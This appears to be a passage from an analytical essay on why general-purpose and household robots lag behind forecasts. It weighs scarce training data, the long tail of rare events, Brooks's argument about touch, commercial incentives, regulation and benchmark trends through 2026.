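The best-known estimate of how much training data robots lack comes from the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*. He says a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model. Robots need video paired with the commands that moved the robot, and the largest such dataset reported by August 2025 held about one year of it (π0's 10,000 hours is slightly more). At current rates of collection, he writes, a general-purpose robot would be 100,000 years away.

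That last step is only an illustration, since nobody expects the rate to stay the same. If the total doubled every year, it would reach 100,000 years of data in about 17 years, and if it grew tenfold every year, in five. It is also unclear whether robots need as much data as language models do. Sergey Levine, who teaches at Berkeley and co-founded Physical Intelligence, told Patel in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* that his company's dataset was 10 to 100 times smaller than those used to train models on images and text. He didn't know whether robots would need that much. The two estimates of the gap differ at least a thousandfold, partly because they use different comparisons, so its size is very uncertain. But optimists accept that there is a gap. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, one of Levine's colleagues says the company has to create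 its own data because robot actions aren't freely available on the internet.

Simulation is one of three ways Goldberg considers to fill the gap faster than by teleoperation. It works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, which helps to explain why running came early. It works badly for handling objects, because an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Levine is somewhat more hopeful. He argues that simulation can't teach a model anything new about the world but can let it rehearse, as a pilot does in a simulator knowing that a real flight comes next. He says this becomes useful once the model has learned from enough real data.

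Video is the second possibility, and YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it. But Goldberg says that recovering exact finger movements from flat images is an unsolved problem that researchers don't expect to solve in the foreseeable future. Later evidence goes somewhat against him. Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that skills begin to transfer from videos of people to robots as the models get larger. Its later policy π0.7, trained partly on such videos, matched the company's own specialised policies at making coffee, folding laundry and assembling boxes, according to Live in the Future. Six of the eight best policies rated by Yang and colleagues are world-action models, the design that starts from a video generator. All of these models also learned from robot data, so they don't show that video alone is enough.

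Goldberg prefers the third way, putting robots to work on a narrow job, saving the data they record, and expanding into related jobs. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, sorted more than 100 million packages in four years and collected 22 years of robot data. Its machines still drop a package a few times an hour, and people help them. The machines combine learned models with what Goldberg calls "good old-fashioned engineering", meaning modules based on geometry and physics that engineers can test separately. Goldberg has an interest in recommending this approach because it is his company's business model, but he says he has heard that Waymo works in a similar way.

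Tesla is evidence against the idea that the amount of data decides the date. At 30 miles an hour, its customers' 7.4 billion miles come to about 28,000 years of driving, compared with 76 years for Waymo's test miles when it opened in Chandler. Tesla presumably kept only part of the data its cars collected, but even 1% would be several times what Waymo had. What a company records and what its engineers build around the learned model must also matter a great deal.

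### The long tail

A long tail is a large collection of events that are each rare but together are common. In the invented example below, a driverless car faces four groups of problems, each causing one failure per 100 miles, so before any fixes the car fails once every 25 miles.

| Kinds of problem | Each one occurs every | Miles needed to meet 95% of them | Miles between failures once engineers have fixed this row and those above |
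|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 miles | 3,000 | 33 |
| 100 | 10,000 miles | 30,000 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 miles | 300,000 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1 million miles | 3 million | Very many |

After 3,000 miles of driving, the engineers have fixed all of a self-driving car's common problems, and it can probably give a visitor a half-hour ride without a fault. But they have removed only a quarter of the failures, and each further quarter takes ten times as much driving as the last. A forecaster who assumes the early pace will continue will therefore predict success years too early.

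This fits driving well. Karpathy had his perfect ride in about 2014, six years before the Chandler service, and years of testing had not prepared Waymo for the San Francisco power cut. In a 2025 debate published as *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025), the MIT roboticist Leslie Kaelbling warned that without mathematical models of the world, engineers risk building "systems that work, until they suddenly don't" (MIT CSAIL, *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*). Daniela Rus, who directs CSAIL, disagreed. She thinks data captures rare events that programmers would miss, so her group records volunteers cooking in a test kitchen.

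Household robots still fail at ordinary things, as RoboColosseum's trials in unfamiliar places showed, so the long tail of rare events doesn't explain why they are late. Rare events become the main obstacle only after a robot can handle common ones, and most of the delay they cause in homes may still be to come.

Levine thinks that delay will be shorter than it was for cars. Nobody would let a child learn to drive alone, he says, but most parents would let one wash the dishes. A robot that drops a sock can pick it up and learn from the mistake, while a car often can't recover from one. Language models also supply some common sense about situations a robot has never met, such as what might happen on a floor with a "slippery" sign. In Levine's laboratory, a laundry robot picked up two T-shirts by accident and threw the second back in the bin when it got in the way, although nobody had set out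 to collect data for that. Levine accepts that some handling is dangerous, though, and a robot that lifts frail people or carries hot pans would face a similar problem to a car.

### Touch

Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, argues that companies are collecting the wrong kind of data, so collecting more won't help. He describes an experiment in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbles, drops matches and takes four times as long, although she can see everything and still feels the forces in her muscles. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, roughly 1,000 of them in each fingertip.

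Humanoid companies hope that a network can learn hand skills from raw examples, as other networks learned speech, image recognition and language. Brooks replies that in all those cases engineers used what they knew about people to prepare the data. Speech systems start from signal processing developed for telephones, image networks copy features of the visual cortex, and language models start from text already split into word-like pieces. Nobody can do this for touch yet, because there is no established way to record, store and replay it. Figure and Tesla were nevertheless planning in 2025 to train their humanoids mainly on video of people working, which Tesla collected from workers wearing helmets and backpacks with five cameras.

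Baxter's history supports him, since Rethink added force sensing in its successor, Sawyer. The trials by Leet and colleagues also support him, because the gripper readings couldn't confirm that the robot held a bowl. But the stronger models could check by lifting the bowl, which suggests that sight can sometimes replace touch, though it takes longer. And touch played no part in the delay of self-driving cars.

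The best evidence against Brooks comes from two of Holson's household challenges, which his essay singled out to show how far robots were from human dexterity: hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand. Within three months, Physical Intelligence's robot had cleaned off the peanut butter. It didn't try the shirt because its gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve, a problem with the gripper's shape rather than with touch. Most of the chores the company tried took less than nine hours of new data each. An ordinary image-and-text model with no previous robot training completed none of them when the company trained it on the same data.

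Those results weaken Brooks's claim that robots trained largely by sight can't learn delicate work. They don't refute his claim about human-level hands, because the policies succeeded only about half the time and mostly did tasks a camera can follow. A reader of his essay objected that a woman born without a sense of touch lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that she couldn't do most factory jobs as they exist now, and that humanoid companies promise robots that can.

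Researchers have also begun to record touch. Rus's volunteers wear sensors that measure fingertip pressure, and another MIT group has built a glove that holds a touch-sensing robot hand next to the wearer's own hand. If touch is what's missing, these data should eventually improve results on tasks where the robot can't see what it is holding.

Brooks concluded that the first profitable humanoid robot with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away, which means after September 2035. GXO hopes to make a return on its Digit humanoids within a couple of years. If it does, and if carrying totes counts as minimal dexterity, his forecast could turn out to be wrong.

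### Money and permission

Brooks, whose company sells wheeled warehouse robots, says investors have asked him why it bothers when everyone knows that two-legged humanoids will take over most human jobs in two years. In that market, founders who give cautious dates have a harder time raising money. Figure was valued at $39 billion in September 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and Musk has said that Optimus could bring in $30 trillion in revenue. Jensen Huang, whose company sells chips for robots, told journalists in March 2025 that humanoids were "a few-years-away problem", Scientific American reported.

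Incentives explain why Musk keeps postponing his dates without predicting a longer wait. They don't explain why researchers with no robot to sell expected laundry-folding by 2022, or why Simon expected machines to do all work by 1980. Sceptics also have commercial interests. Brooks competes with the humanoid makers for customers and investors, and Goldberg recommends what Ambi already does.

Regulation has mostly delayed robotaxi companies by months, as in Waymo's expansion in California, although Cruise never recovered from losing its permits. Regulation can't explain why robots were slow to learn to fold shirts, because researchers don't need a permit to teach them in a laboratory.

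Safety could matter more for humanoids that share a room with people. A robot twice as tall as another of the same shape weighs eight times as much, and its legs carry at least eight times the energy when it falls. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot, and expects no regulator to certify one for shared spaces until someone designs a safer kind. A commenter who appears to work for Agility Robotics replied that standards bodies were already extending their rules to humanoids, and that the company had a two-year plan for a robot that could safely leave its fenced work area. Until then, factories can keep humanoids behind fences, which isn't practical in a home.

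Costs also fall more slowly for machines than for software. Brooks, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger, guesses that today's machines may be about four times as large as they need to be, so their price might fall to about a quarter of what it is now. Further cuts would be harder because robots still have to lift real loads.

### Different speeds

Brooks's broadest explanation is that research, hype, large-scale use and economic change move at different speeds, and that people infer one from another. In his January 2026 scorecard, he gives SpaceX's Falcon 9 as an example of unusually fast growth in the use of a complex machine. Its launches grew by 38% a year for eight years, which surprised him, but hype can grow that much in a month. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* makes a similar point with electricity, which took about 40 years to replace steam in factories.

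Unplanned events tend to add to the delay. Brooks had predicted regular tourist flights to the edge of space, more than one a week, by 2026. In January, Blue Origin paused its flights for two years to work on landing people on the Moon, and the prediction failed. Brooks says such events usually slow a technology down, although a war can speed one up. Company schedules normally assume that nothing will go wrong, so it makes sense to add time to them.

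The explanation accounts for the gap between Google's first driverless ride in 2015 and Waymo's tenth city in 2026, but not for missed forecasts of what a laboratory could do, such as the LEGO milestone, where nobody had to sell or approve anything. It also allows for some stages to be fast. Waymo's rides in California grew by 50% in a year, a faster rate than Falcon 9's.

### The case that the old record no longer applies

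Levine's forecast is the strongest version of the optimists' case because he gives a definite date for a task far harder than folding a shirt. In 2025 his median estimate was five years for a robot that could run a house by itself. The owner would tell it once when to make dinner and do the laundry, and it would work for six months or a year, checking in about the shopping.

Levine argues that the self-driving cars of 2009 were a poor precedent. Their engineers could build a good demonstration, but the cars' perception broke down in new places and they had no common sense. Robots in 2025 started with models that had common sense and whose perception carried over to new places. They can also begin with small jobs where mistakes do little harm, as coding assistants began by completing single functions, and take on more as they improve. Once a robot does something people want, each hour of work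 produces data that makes the next robot better. People can help it learn without controlling it, because a sufficiently good policy learns even from spoken instructions such as "put the cup in the sink". And companies are now building these systems on an industrial scale, which he compares to the Apollo programme, whereas earlier work was mostly research.

Later results strengthen the case. GPT-6 Astra outranks most specialised policies without any robot training, and the best simulated scores have risen much faster since June 2026. Yang and colleagues estimate that the best policy would succeed at least half the time on 11% of RoboDojo's tasks in July and on 44% by late October. If general models can control robots, then robots improve whenever those models do, and the companies paying for that work have far more money than any robot maker.

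AI may also speed up robotics research itself. Leet and colleagues describe a study by Berman and colleagues that tested twelve general models in simulation. The models did better when they wrote code, trained policies and directed them than when they controlled the robot directly. Writing and training policies is much of what robotics researchers do, so if models take over that work, progress could speed up in a way that past records wouldn't show. Nobody has measured this effect for robots, and it wouldn't make physical trials faster, but it is a difference from 2015.

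### The sceptics' reply

Sceptics answer that people in every earlier wave of optimism also had a reason to think their time was different. In 1961 Heinrich Ernst, a student at MIT, connected a mechanical hand to a computer and had it stack blocks. Gates pointed to cheap computing and sensors in 2007, and Rethink said in 2012 that Baxter had common sense. Car executives made most of their forecasts in the years just after the breakthrough in image recognition. Each of these advances was real, but useful robots still took much longer than people expected. Even Russ Tedrake, who argued for the data side in the 2025 debate, says that solving robotics "may take decades".

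This reply is a good reason not to be confident in a 2030 date, but it is much weaker evidence that nothing has changed. The same reply could have been made just as well about deep learning in 2012 and driverless taxis in 2020, and it would have been wrong both times. Brooks made roughly that mistake when he predicted that driverless taxis would not let riders choose their own stops before 2032.

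A better test of the optimists' claim that general models bring common sense is whether these models do better than specialised policies in places neither has seen. In RoboColosseum's direct comparisons they did so more often than not, but they still failed at the great majority of tasks. The optimists seem to be right about what has changed, but the results so far don't show that it is enough for robots to work on their own in a house.

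Levine also hoped that in the nearer term, within one or two years and so by about September 2027, a robot would be doing something that people really wanted done. His company said in February 2026 that its partners were already solving real problems with its models, and DYNA's towel-folding robots arguably meet the description too. Nobody has yet shown the next step in his argument, that robots at work will collect data that quickly teaches them other jobs.

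### What this means for benchmark trends

The explanations disagree about whether a steep rise in simulated scores should shorten a forecast for real robots.

| Explanation | If simulated scores keep rising | What would shorten the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's paradox | Scores are a better guide than intuition, because they measure difficulty directly | Forecasters using measurements |
| Scarce data | Scores and real skill should rise together, if the new skill comes from general models or video | Cheaper data, which video and working robots may already be providing |
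| Long tail | Scores will mislead, because a simulator contains only the problems someone put in it | Robots that can make mistakes safely and recover |
| Touch | Scores will mislead for tasks that depend on contact, which simulators model badly | Sensors and recordings that don't yet exist at scale |
| Incentives | Little effect on scores, although companies choose which ones to publish | Forecasts from people with nothing to sell |
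| Permission, cost and different speeds | Scores will mislead anyone who reads them as dates for products | Experience, as in Waymo's later cities |

The explanations that give the most reason to expect a shorter delay concern how robots learn a skill, while those that give reason to expect another disappointment mostly concern what happens afterward. Given the developments of 2026, a forecaster could therefore reasonably move the date for an impressive demonstration in an unfamiliar kitchen several years earlier, and move the date for a dependable robot housekeeper by much less.

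Yang and colleagues suggest adding RoboDojo's physical tasks to their rating scale, which would check part of this. If ratings on real robots then rise about as fast as ratings in simulation, data was probably the main obstacle in the laboratory. If they lag, and lag most on tasks with delicate contact, Brooks's argument about touch will look much stronger.
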